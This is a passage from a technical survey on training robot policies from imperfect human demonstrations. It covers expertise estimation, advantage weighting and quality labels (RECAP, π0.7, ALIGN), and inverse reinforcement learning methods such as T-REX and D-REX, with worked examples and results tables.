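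Expertise can also vary with the situation. For example, an operator may be good at grasping but bad at placing. Beliaev and colleagues tested this with three simulated tasks in a row and three artificial demonstrators, each perfect at one task and nearly random at the other two. The learned policy scored 0.70, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44. But on human recordings, ratings that varied with the situation did not improve results, so the team gave each person a single rating.

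The table compares ILEED on robomimic's Square task with the recurrent policy from Mandlekar and colleagues' study.

| Operators | Recurrent cloning | ILEED | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Worse" | 39.3% | 46.7% | 7.4 |
| "Okay" | 45.3% | 53.3% | 8.0 |
| "Better" | 66.0% | 72.7% | 6.7 |
| "Worse" and "okay" | 55.3% | 59.3% | 4.0 |
| "Worse" and "better" | 73.3% | 77.3% | 4.0 |
| "Okay" and "better" | 74.0% | 77.3% | 3.3 |
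| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0.0 |

The average rises from 61.6% to 66.4%, but ILEED helped most with two operators of similar skill and not at all with all six. If it works by distinguishing skilled operators from unskilled ones, it should help most when the data mixes them. The mixed sets are larger, which may leave less room for improvement, and each figure averages only three training runs. Still, something other than the expertise ratings may have produced part of the improvement.

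There is better evidence that the model's expertise estimates reflect actual skill. Beliaev's team sorted online chess players into five groups by rating and trained the model on their endgames without giving it the rules. The estimated expertise rose with each group, but only from 0.921 for the lowest-rated to 0.933 for the highest.

A more basic limitation is that ILEED treats lack of skill as random scatter. An operator who stops short of the shelf every time is predictable and could get a high rating. Scatter was also a poor guide to skill in Belkhale and colleagues' analysis of the robomimic operators. If every operator has the same bad habit, comparing them can't reveal it.

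### Weighting by advantage

Engineers can instead base the weight on what happened after the action. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) fits a value function to the recorded returns, uses it to estimate each action's advantage $A$, and clones the actions with weight $\exp(A/\beta)$. The positive number $\beta$ controls how sharply the weights differ.

The exponential comes from a compromise. Engineers want actions with a high advantage, but they also want to stay near the operators' policy $\pi_D$, because nobody knows how well unrecorded actions would work. So they look for the policy that maximises

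$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[A(s,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_D)$$

The solution is $\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_D(a\mid s)\exp(A(s,a)/\beta)$. Because the recordings are samples from $\pi_D$, ordinary supervised learning with each recording weighted by $\exp(A/\beta)$ trains a policy toward this improved one.

Suppose three operators acted differently in the same situation, with advantages of +1, 0 and −1. At $\beta=1$ the weights are 2.72, 1 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum gives the shares in the second row of the table. The last column is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares, a standard measure of how many equally weighted examples the data is equivalent to.

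| $\beta$ | Advantage +1 | Advantage 0 | Advantage −1 | Effective examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% | 1.0 |

At $\beta=0.25$, the three weighted recordings are equivalent to one, as if the engineers had deleted the other two. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) argue in *π*0.6* that weighting in general discards or heavily discounts much of the data, and so amounts to a kind of filtering. A larger $\beta$ keeps more of the data but also gives the worse actions more weight. A low weight also can't teach the policy that an action was bad, because it only makes the action matter less.

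### Giving the policy a label

Quality conditioning keeps every recording at full weight and adds a quality label to the policy's input. In the shelf example, operators stopped before the shelf in 30 of the 100 recordings. Suppose someone labels the recordings "good" if the operator carried on and "bad" if the operator stopped, and gets one label in five wrong in each group. The "good" recordings then include 56 of the 70 where the operator carried on and 6 of the 30 where the operator stopped. A policy trained with these labels and given the label "good" should stop before the shelf with probability 6/62, or 9.7%, instead of 30%.

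However, deleting the 38 "bad" recordings and cloning the rest would also give 9.7%. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, a policy given the label "good" would learn exactly what a policy trained only on the good recordings learns, so the objection to weighting applies to labels as well. Keeping the 38 recordings can therefore help only because real networks and datasets are limited. All 100 recordings train one network to recognise the cup and control the arm, and the label only has to account for the differences between good and bad behaviour.

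Labels also allow *guidance*, a way of exaggerating those differences. During training, the engineers leave out the label in some examples, so the policy can act with or without it. At run time they combine the two versions:

$$\pi_\gamma(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid \text{good},s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

At $\gamma=1$ this is the policy conditioned on the label "good". At $\gamma=2$ the probability of stopping falls from 9.7% to 2.6%, even though one label in five is wrong. Guidance compares the good recordings with the whole collection, so deleting the bad ones would leave nothing to compare against.

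### RECAP

Amin's team at the robotics company Physical Intelligence built the best-known system of this kind, RECAP, in November 2025. The team first trains a vision-language-action model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations labelled by quality. The robot then practises a particular task, sometimes with an operator who takes over when it goes wrong. Finally, the team retrains the policy on the demonstrations, the robot's attempts and the operator's corrections together.

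The labels come from a value function. A person marks each episode as a success or a failure. Every step before the end earns a reward of −1, a successful ending earns 0, and a failed ending earns a large penalty. In a successful episode, the return from any moment is therefore minus the number of steps left. The team scales these returns to lie between −1 and 0, using the length of each task's longest episode, sorts them into 201 bins, and trains a network to predict the bin from the camera images and the instruction. The network gives a probability for every bin, and the value is the average of the bins weighted by those probabilities. If half the operators need three more seconds when the cup is halfway to the shelf and the other half need ten, the network can put half its probability on each, and the average is 6.5 seconds.

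When fine-tuning on a task, the team computes an action's advantage over the next 50 steps, which is one second on these robots:

$$A(o_t,a_t)=\sum_{k=0}^{49} r_{t+k}+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t)$$

Before scaling, a state with an expected 6.5 seconds left has a value of −325. If the operator spends the next second waiting and the expected time left doesn't change, the advantage is $-50-325+325=-50$, or −1 for each step lost. If the expected time left instead falls to 250 steps over that second, the advantage is $-50-250+325=+25$.

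RECAP then reduces this number to a yes-or-no label. The prompt contains "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. In pretraining, the team set the thresholds so that about 30% of the demonstration data counted as positive, so "negative" includes much ordinary, competent behaviour. For the robot's own attempts, the positive share was usually about 40%. Training omits the label 30% of the time, and at run time the robot gets the positive label.

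The team makes two exceptions. It labels every operator correction as positive, which assumes that operators always correct well. It also labels all of a task's demonstrations as positive when it first fine-tunes the policy on them, because this worked slightly better. RECAP is therefore ordinary behaviour cloning at that stage.

The tests gave a two-armed robot four long, fiddly tasks: folding T-shirts and shorts, folding a wider range of laundry (scored on button-up shirts, among the hardest items), making a double espresso on a commercial machine, and assembling and labeling cardboard boxes in a factory. The final policy completed more than twice as many espressos and varied laundry items per hour as the policy fine-tuned on demonstrations alone, and failed about half as often. It succeeded over 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry.

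Two rounds of practice, each with 300 attempts and no corrections, raised the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by 50%. Box assembly slowed after the first round but reached twice its original rate after the second. The team also tried to stop the robot from folding a shirt with its collar face down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded the shirt correctly in 97% of trials.

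Most of these gains came after the team added the robot's own practice, so they are stronger evidence for learning from a robot's mistakes than for learning from an operator's. The pretraining stage is more relevant here because it used only human demonstrations. Policies pretrained with advantage labels and then fine-tuned on demonstrations did better than policies given the same fine-tuning without the labelled pretraining. RECAP's value function only predicts how the recorded behaviour usually turns out, which is less than what the offline reinforcement learning methods that failed on robomimic's human data were designed to do.

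Amin and colleagues also compared advantage labels with advantage weights, using the same practice data for T-shirts and shorts. Advantage-weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate, but its policy was much slower and barely improved on the policy fine-tuned on demonstrations. This supports their objection to weighting, but the weighted policy started from a model pretrained without advantage labels, which may explain some of the difference.

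### Speed, quality and mistakes

In April 2026 the same company published a model with more descriptive labels. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, add three pieces of information to the prompt:

- **Speed** is the length of the episode, rounded to the nearest 500 steps. An episode of between 1,750 and 2,250 steps gets the label "2000".
- **Quality** is a score from 1 to 5 that a person gives the whole episode.
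- **Mistake** records whether the robot made an error, such as a missed grasp, during a particular stretch of the episode. People mark these stretches by hand, fairly coarsely.

Training leaves out all three labels (quality, mistakes and length) in 15% of examples, and otherwise drops each one 5% of the time. At run time, the team asks for quality 5, no mistakes, and a length at the 15th percentile for the task, which is faster than most recordings but still well within their range. The team can also apply guidance to these labels, at strengths between 1.3 and 2.2.

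These labels let the team train on failed demonstrations, clumsy successes and thousands of attempts by older policies, including RECAP's. Without further training on individual tasks, the resulting model roughly matched RECAP's specialised policies on espresso, boxes and laundry, and completed more boxes and varied laundry per hour. A model trained on the same data without the labels did worse on all of these tasks, especially in speed.

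That comparison shows that labels help when the training set includes poor recordings, but those recordings could instead be left out. The team tested that alternative on laundry data of decreasing quality, and the policy trained with labels kept improving as worse recordings were added.

A computer can read the speed label off the file, but the label is coarse. On robots that take 50 steps a second, a 500-step interval lasts ten seconds, so a two-second pause before the shelf will usually leave the label unchanged. An episode may also be short because the task was easy, for instance if the cup started near the shelf. The policy might then learn to associate "fast" with easy layouts as much as with brisk movement. RECAP's advantage largely avoids this problem because it compares each action with what usually happens from the same situation.

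### Getting the policy to use the label

A label in the prompt has no effect if the network doesn't use it, and apparently many networks don't. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) checks for this by comparing the training updates produced by the true advantage values with those produced by random ones. The two pointed in almost the same direction, so the policy was learning nearly the same behaviour whatever the label. This is plausible for the cup task too, because good and bad operators do much the same thing for most of the way to the shelf, and the label improves the predictions only at a few moments.

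*Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes the winning entry in the online round of a clothes-folding competition, reports cases where the robot made the movements for one garment when the input named another. The suspected cause was that a single label at the start of the input was too weak a signal, so the system was changed to feed the garment type and the advantage label into every layer of the network that produces the actions.

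In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested the same remedy and a new way of producing the labels on real robots. They argue that turning a continuous score into a yes or no introduces errors into RECAP's labels. The score is the difference between two uncertain estimates. If their errors are independent and equally large, the difference is about 1.4 times as uncertain as either estimate, and a small error can flip the label when the score is near the threshold.

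ALIGN predicts the label directly. It trains a network on pairs of images from ordinary demonstrations, where a pair counts as positive if the second image comes more than 30 frames after the first. The trained network compares each moment of every recording with the moment 50 frames earlier. If the task has progressed normally, the images should look more than 30 frames apart, and the moment gets a positive label. If the operator has paused or dropped something, the images should look closer together or out of order.

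ALIGN adds the label to a signal that the action network already receives. A flow policy needs this signal to track how far it has got in turning noise into an action, and the signal adjusts the calculations in every layer.

One robot had to stack three bowls and another had to hang a key on a hook. For each task, the team combined 100 normal demonstrations with 100 in which operators deliberately made failed attempts and then recovered. Each figure in the table comes from 30 trials.

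| Training data and labels | Where the label goes | Bowls | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal demonstrations, no labels | – | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| All demonstrations, no labels | – | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| All, RECAP-style labels | Prompt | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| All, ALIGN's labels | Prompt | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| All, ALIGN's labels | Every layer of the action network | 90.0% | 56.7% |

Adding the retry-heavy recordings without labels made little difference. When labels were fed into every layer, the policy succeeded far more often than with the normal demonstrations alone, as the fourth view predicts. The benefit of each separate step is less certain. On the key task, moving from RECAP-style labels to ALIGN's raised the number of successes from 8 to 12 out of 30, though the labels became only slightly more accurate. Wang and colleagues say their results don't establish that each of the two changes helps independently.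 Their main comparison also lacks a policy trained only on the moments with positive labels, so it can't separate the value of keeping the poor moments from the value of identifying them.

A side experiment, in which the team trained one policy on three tasks, suggests that weak prompts are a general problem. The policy never unscrewed a bottle cap or hung the key when only the written instruction named the task. When every layer also received the task's category, it unscrewed the cap in 73.3% of attempts and hung the key in 50.0%.

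### Costly and unreliable labels

The labels in these systems differ in how much human work they require. ILEED needs only operator IDs, which DROID and many other datasets already include. ALIGN gets its training labels from the order of the frames. RECAP needs people to judge every episode, step in when the robot fails and reset the scene, and π0.7 needs people to score episodes and find the mistakes in them. Automatic labels take less human work, but they depend on a model's estimate of progress, which may itself reflect the operators' habits.

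In *Robo-ValueRL*, Xia, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse the finished policy performs when the labels are less reliable. Their value function estimates how far a task has progressed, and the change in that estimate over a short stretch determines whether the prompt describes the action as low, neutral or high quality. They trained three versions of the value function that differed only in how many past images they received, and used each to label the same demonstrations. One task was inserting a chip into a slot with millimetre precision, and the other was taking apart blocks and sorting them by colour.

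| Past images | Size of the drop in value after an error | Chip insertion | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 28% | 44% |
| 5 | 41.1 | 46% | 60% |
| 30 | 35.8 | 30% | 42% |

The value function that used five past images reacted most strongly to errors, and policies trained with its labels performed much better. All three versions put the stages of a task in the right order about 95% of the time, so a value function can look accurate over a whole episode and still score individual actions badly. Xia's team proposes measures like these as a quick test before training a policy. The differences in policy success are large, but three value functions are too few to establish how well the test works.

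The best definition of "high quality" also depended on the task. A strict rule, which accepted the top 30% of actions based on a 20-frame lookahead, worked better for the chip, where short, exact movements matter. A softer rule, which accepted the top 50% based on a 60-frame lookahead, worked better for the blocks, where a useful action may take longer to show its benefit. Plain behaviour cloning improved little beyond 50 hours of mixed data, but the policies with labels kept improving up to 120 hours.

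Labelling demonstrations can lose useful data in much the same way as filtering them does. People rarely fumbled when picking up the circuit board, so plain cloning made the fewest grasping errors of any method, though it also copied their hesitant attempts at insertion. Strict labels reduced the insertion errors but led to more failures early in the task. Xia and colleagues suggest that the strict rule had excluded examples of routine steps such as grasping. Those examples stayed in the training set, but without the label that the robot received at run time.

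Robo-ValueRL also gives a reason to doubt RECAP's assumption that operators' corrections are always good. Starting from a chip-insertion policy with a 46% success rate, the team collected 500 rollouts with human corrections. Training on all the corrections as if they were good lowered the success rate to 20%. Using the value function to select the good parts gave 56%, and 86% after three rounds. This later stage learns corrections only from the high-scoring parts of the rollouts, so the result supports grading the data more than keeping all of it.

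### Asking for behaviour the data rarely contains

Engineers also use quality labels to request behavior from the trained policy, and the recordings may contain few examples of what they request. Suppose 15 of the 100 cup recordings are fast and 20 have a quality score of 5. If speed and quality are unrelated, about three recordings are both fast and scored 5, and if the careful operators are also the slow ones, there may be none. A policy given both labels must then combine what it has learned about each. Leaving out labels at random during training should help, because the policy also learns the effect of each label alone. Ai and colleagues note that faster episodes often have fewer mistakes, which makes their particular request easier to meet.

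Amin's team found that high guidance strengths drove the robot's actions to the edge of what it had learned and could make its movements too aggressive. The team kept guidance moderate and relied mostly on stricter thresholds during training.

Changes to the scene or instructions cause a similar difficulty. In *DistAL* (2026), researchers took a fine-tuned vision-language-action model and trained it further with advantage labels, using 50 labelled rollouts per task. This improved overall performance, while training on only the successful rollouts did not, which favours labels over simple filtering. But when the researchers changed the scene layout, the model trained with labels succeeded 64.0% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the original model. With reworded instructions, the rates were 65.6% and 76.6%. A second way of computing the advantage led to almost the same drops, so the researchers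 attribute them to advantage conditioning on that set of rollouts rather than to their particular reward.

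## The case for inferring what imperfect operators wanted

A policy trained with weights or quality labels still copies recorded actions, so it rarely does anything the operators didn't do. The fifth view is that engineers should infer the operators' goal and let the robot find its own way to reach it. If the operators wanted the cup upright on the shelf, a robot that had learned this goal could skip their pauses, place the cup more neatly than any of them did, and plan a new route if somebody moved the shelf.

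### From behaviour to reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, reversing the usual reinforcement learning problem of finding good behaviour for a given reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of rewards that make an observed policy optimal. The set is very large and includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. They suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

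For plain imitation, the exact reward may not matter. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward, even if it never recovers that reward. A robot meant to do better than its operators needs a more accurate reward.

It also needs some way to allow for mistakes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that people usually choose good paths but sometimes choose worse ones. Their model describes a path $\zeta$ by a list of features $f_\zeta$, which for the cup might include the distance from the bottle and the time taken. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights $\theta$, and the probability of a path is

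$$P(\zeta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equally good paths are equally likely, and a path that is better by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. To find the weights, a program compares the average features of the recorded paths with the averages that the model predicts. It raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the recordings, and repeats this until the two match.

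The team tested the model on GPS data from over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Its features included road types, speeds and turns. On average, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

Many other methods apply the same idea to single actions and add a *rationality parameter*, $\beta$:

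$$P(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting perfectly afterwards. At $\beta=0$ the operator acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows the operator chooses the best action more reliably. Researchers call this model *Boltzmann rationality* or noisy rationality.

The two versions can produce different rewards from the same recordings because they can assign different probabilities to the same routes. In an example from Ziebart's team, three equally good routes lead to the same place, and two of them share their first stretch. The path version gives each route a probability of one third. The action version splits the probability at each junction, so it gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the others.

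### Random errors and systematic errors

When there are only two actions, the model is easy to invert. If operators choose the first action with probability $P$, its inferred advantage in reward over the second is

$$r=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

In the earlier example, operators carried on to the shelf in 70 recordings and stopped short of it in 30. With $\beta=1$, the inferred reward for carrying on is higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. A robot that maximises this reward carries on every time, while a cloned policy stops three times in ten. The improvement comes from maximising the reward, since a robot that sampled its actions from the fitted model would stop as often as the operators did.

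Maximising the reward also exaggerates any mistake that most operators make. Suppose that the cup should stand with its handle facing outwards, and that rotating it before placing it is better by 1. If operators erred at random with $\beta=1$, they would rotate the cup 73% of the time, and the formula would correctly give a difference of 1. But suppose the controller makes rotation awkward, as some of Li's participants found in VR, so that operators rotate the cup only 20% of the time. The formula then gives

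$$r=\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8}\approx-1.39$$

The inferred reward for rotating has the wrong sign because the model has no term for an awkward controller and can account for the missing rotations only as a preference against rotating. A cloned policy would still rotate the cup in one attempt out of five, but a robot that maximised the inferred reward would never rotate it. Recording more demonstrations would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Changing $\beta$ doesn't help either, since the estimate is −2.77 at $\beta=0.5$ and −0.69 at $\beta=2$, and stays negative for every positive $\beta$.

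The noise model can therefore account for occasional slips, especially those that become rarer as more is at stake, but it treats a systematic error as a preference. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) mentions this danger for robot arms, where a person unfamiliar with the controls may lead the robot to infer the wrong goal.

### Many explanations for the same behaviour

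Adding the difficulty of rotating the cup to the model can correct the learned reward, but the recordings don't determine how large that difficulty is. If rotation takes effort $c$, operators behave as if it were worth $r-c$. Setting $c = 2.39$ gives the correct value, $r = 1$, but other assumptions fit the recordings equally well. Every row in this table predicts that operators rotate the cup 20% of the time.

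| Assumption about the operators | Inferred value of rotating |
|---|---|
| Noisily rational, and rotation is easy | −1.39 |
| Noisily rational, and rotation costs an effort of 2.39 | +1 |
| Noisily rational, and rotation costs an effort of 5 | +3.61 |
| Perverse, and more likely to choose the worse action ($\beta=-1$) | +1.39 |
| Acting from habit, whatever the reward | Any value |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that this problem is general. It describes a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. An observer who knows the person's behaviour perfectly still knows only the result, $p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always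 produce that behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help choose among the many explanations of a person's behavior. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that the person wants nothing and acts from habit, or that they wanted exactly the actions they took, each for its own sake. A few extra characters can also turn a program that describes a sensible reward and planner into one that reverses both, so "wants to rotate the cup and struggles" is about as simple as "wants to avoid rotating it and is perverse".

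They also argue that the true explanation of a person's behaviour is much more complex than the useless ones, because it has to include the size of every bias. This part is a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation.

Watching people in more settings can resolve some other ambiguities. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed that a noisily rational person's reward can be recovered from behaviour in sufficiently different environments, if we know how the person turns rewards into actions. Without that knowledge, the operator who dislikes rotation and the operator who struggles with it could still act alike across many kitchens.

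Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inference is hopeless. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Engineers can supply such assumptions too. In a robot laboratory, this seems fairly easy for the main goal, because the operators were told to put the cup on a shelf and nobody thinks they wanted to drop it. Finer preferences, such as the best speed or angle, are harder to separate from the effects of the controller.

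### How accurate the model of the operator has to be

No model of a person is exact, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, looked for guarantees of this and found few. They measure the error in the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

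A wrong $\beta$ is harmless by this measure, as their earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed. It rescales the inferred reward without changing the order, as in the rotation example. A wrong discount rate is much worse. The discount rate, $\gamma$, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. If the learner assumes a rate that differs at all from the operator's, the error can reach 0.5, where the two rewards are almost unrelated.

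Operators with different goals can act identically. One operator's reward might equal another's plus $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for every step from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function that gives each situation a number. If both operators have discount rate $\gamma$, they behave the same, because the added terms cancel over a long episode, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting situation. But if a learner assumes a different rate, $\gamma'$, the terms leave $(\gamma-\gamma')\Phi(s')$ at each step. If the rates are 0.99 and 0.98 and $\Phi$ is 1,000 in some situation, the leftover is 10 points every time the robot arrives there, which may be far more than the real reward. The learner infers the same reward for both operators, so it must be badly wrong about at least one of them.

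Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for errors about how the world responds to actions. For example, an engineer might assume that the operators knew exactly how the arm would move, even though delayed video had misled them. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), argues that these results should apply to most models of behaviour.

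These are worst cases, and they depend on allowing very strange rewards. Engineers could rule out many such rewards by making the reward depend on only a few features, such as the cup's position and angle. The authors agree that this might help, as long as the true reward is still allowed.

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They did find a worst case of their own, in which a tiny change to the model of the person leads to a large error in the reward. But the change has to affect exactly the actions that happen to be in the dataset, and they think this is unlikely in practice. Under stronger assumptions, they proved that

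$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{model})$$

where $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the inferred and true reward parameters. The KL term measures how much the person's actions differ from the model's predictions in the situations the person visits, and $c$ reflects how sharply the actions distinguish one reward from another. Halving the model's error halves this limit. The main assumption is roughly that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again.

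Hong's team tested this on Lunar Lander, a simulated game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's location from how people flew. The ten players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The team trained a policy to imitate them, then mixed it in growing proportions into a model that assumed nearly perfect flying. As the model became more like the real players, the estimate of the pad's position improved, with no sign that a small modelling error caused a large mistake in the estimate.

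The team had to infer only one number in the experiment, and they could improve the model because they already had a good imitation of the players and knew where the pad was. Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong's team measures error. Rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 for rotating the cup are numerically close but lead a robot to do opposite things.

The two sets of results are compatible, since one concerns guarantees for every possible reward and the other concerns averages under favourable conditions. In the rotation example, even the optimistic bound allows a large error. The model predicts that operators will rotate the cup 73% of the time, but they do so 20% of the time, so the KL term is 0.61.

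### Modelling the bias, or learning it

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a learner with the right model of a person's irrationality can sometimes infer the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person. For example, a perfect operator always rotates the cup whether the benefit is 1 or 10, but an operator who makes more mistakes when less is at stake also reveals how large the benefit is through how often they err.

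The same study shows that using the wrong model of a person can make a learner misjudge what they want. In one example, a person walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a bigger one. A learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. In the study's simulated tests, assuming noisy rationality for everyone did far more harm than the differences between kinds of irrationality.

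Engineers might learn a person's biases from data instead of choosing a model of them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, replaced the assumed planner with one that could be trained like a neural network. This sometimes gave better rewards than a wrong assumption about the person. However, the trainable planner only approximated an exact one, and the approximation lost much more accuracy than learning the bias gained. The team recommends combining flexible learning with what psychologists already know about people's biases.

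Operators also change as they practise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling suboptimal people assumes they act the same way throughout, and studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning. This seems closer to a teleoperation session, where the first ten recordings may be much clumsier than the last ten. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several imperfect people with different levels of skill, whose combined behaviour narrows the set of possible rewards. As with ILEED, comparing operators can't reveal an error they all share, such as one caused by an awkward controller.

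### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Another way to supply the missing information is to ask someone which recordings are better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method named T-REX that learns a reward from such a ranking. A neural network gives each observation a reward, $\hat r(s)$, and the sum over a recording is its predicted return, $\hat J$. If recording $j$ ranks above recording $i$, the loss for the pair is

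$$-\ln\frac{e^{\hat J(j)}}{e^{\hat J(i)}+e^{\hat J(j)}}$$

If the predicted returns are 3 for the better recording and 1 for the worse, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the returns are swapped, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore adjusts the rewards to better match the ranking. Reinforcement learning then optimizes a policy for high predicted return, which may be higher than that of any recording.

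In the rotation example, suppose someone ranks all 20 recordings with a rotated cup above the 80 without. That makes 1,600 pairs in which the better recording contains a rotation, and the network can learn that rotation is good even though most operators avoided it. The ranking adds a judgement about results that the operators' choices alone can't provide. A ranking could still mislead the network if the rotated recordings were slow and clumsy and the person ranking them cared mostly about speed.

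Brown's team tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, they used 12 recordings of partly trained game-playing programs, ranked by their true scores. The table compares the best recording's score with those of T-REX and a method that clones behaviour from video. The scores for the learned policies are the best averages from three training runs.

| Game | Best recording | Cloning from video | T-REX |
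|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best recording in seven games, but a high score doesn't always mean it had learned the right goal. In Q\*bert, the learned reward matched the true score poorly, and the policy scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a tactic that none of the recordings showed. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner.

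When trained on recordings from novice human players, again ranked by true score, T-REX significantly outperformed the best human recording in three of five games. The team also paid online workers to compare videos of the programs' play. The majority judgement was correct for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the programs in five of eight games. T-REX can tolerate some bad rankings, at least when the errors aren't all in the same direction.

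In simulated walking and running tasks, ranking a learning program's recordings by the order in which it produced them usually worked about as well as ranking them by true score. A laboratory might similarly rank an operator's later recordings above earlier ones, though this could fail if the operator gets tired.

### Rankings without a judge

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for a person to rank the demonstrations. Its method, D-REX, clones the demonstrations, then runs the cloned policy with different amounts of noise, replacing a share $\epsilon$ of its actions with random ones. Since more noise usually means worse performance, D-REX ranks the noisier rollouts lower and trains a reward on that ranking, as T-REX does.

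They tested it on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, again with demonstrations from partly trained programs. The policies beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The gain was 77% for a hopping robot and 418% for a running one, and averaged 39% across the Atari games excluding Q\*bert, where the policy exploited a known loophole.

They also derived a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator. The gap between the demonstrator and the best possible policy has to exceed

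$$\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the learned policy's behaviour is from the best policy's. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a reward error of 0.01, the second term alone is 2. A poor demonstrator therefore leaves more room for improvement, as long as the learned reward is accurate. The condition doesn't explain how to get an accurate reward from poor demonstrations.

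Adding noise can help a method identify random errors, but the method may still repeat a systematic one. A policy cloned from the cup recordings rotates the cup 20% of the time. If random actions rotate it half the time, then replacing half of the policy's choices with random ones raises the rate to 35%, and replacing all of them raises it to 50%. Rotation becomes more common in the rollouts that D-REX ranks lower, so D-REX would tend to learn that rotation is bad. D-REX assumes that the demonstrator is better than random, but the operators are worse than random on this part of the task.

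Both methods also require a lot of training after learning the reward. For the Atari games, each policy trained on 50 million frames, or more than nine days of continuous play at normal speed. This much training is harder on a physical robot, because a game can run faster than real time and restart automatically, while a person has to pick up a cup that the robot drops.

### Telling the robot from the operator

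*Adversarial imitation learning* gets its reward from a *discriminator*, a network trained to distinguish recorded behaviour from the robot's, while the robot learns to make its behaviour harder to distinguish. Let $D$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a moment came from the demonstrations. Two common rewards are $-\ln(1-D)$ and $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$. Both are higher when the robot looks more like the demonstrator, so neither separates what an operator wanted from what the operator did. If the operators paused before the shelf, the robot gets a higher reward for pausing there too.

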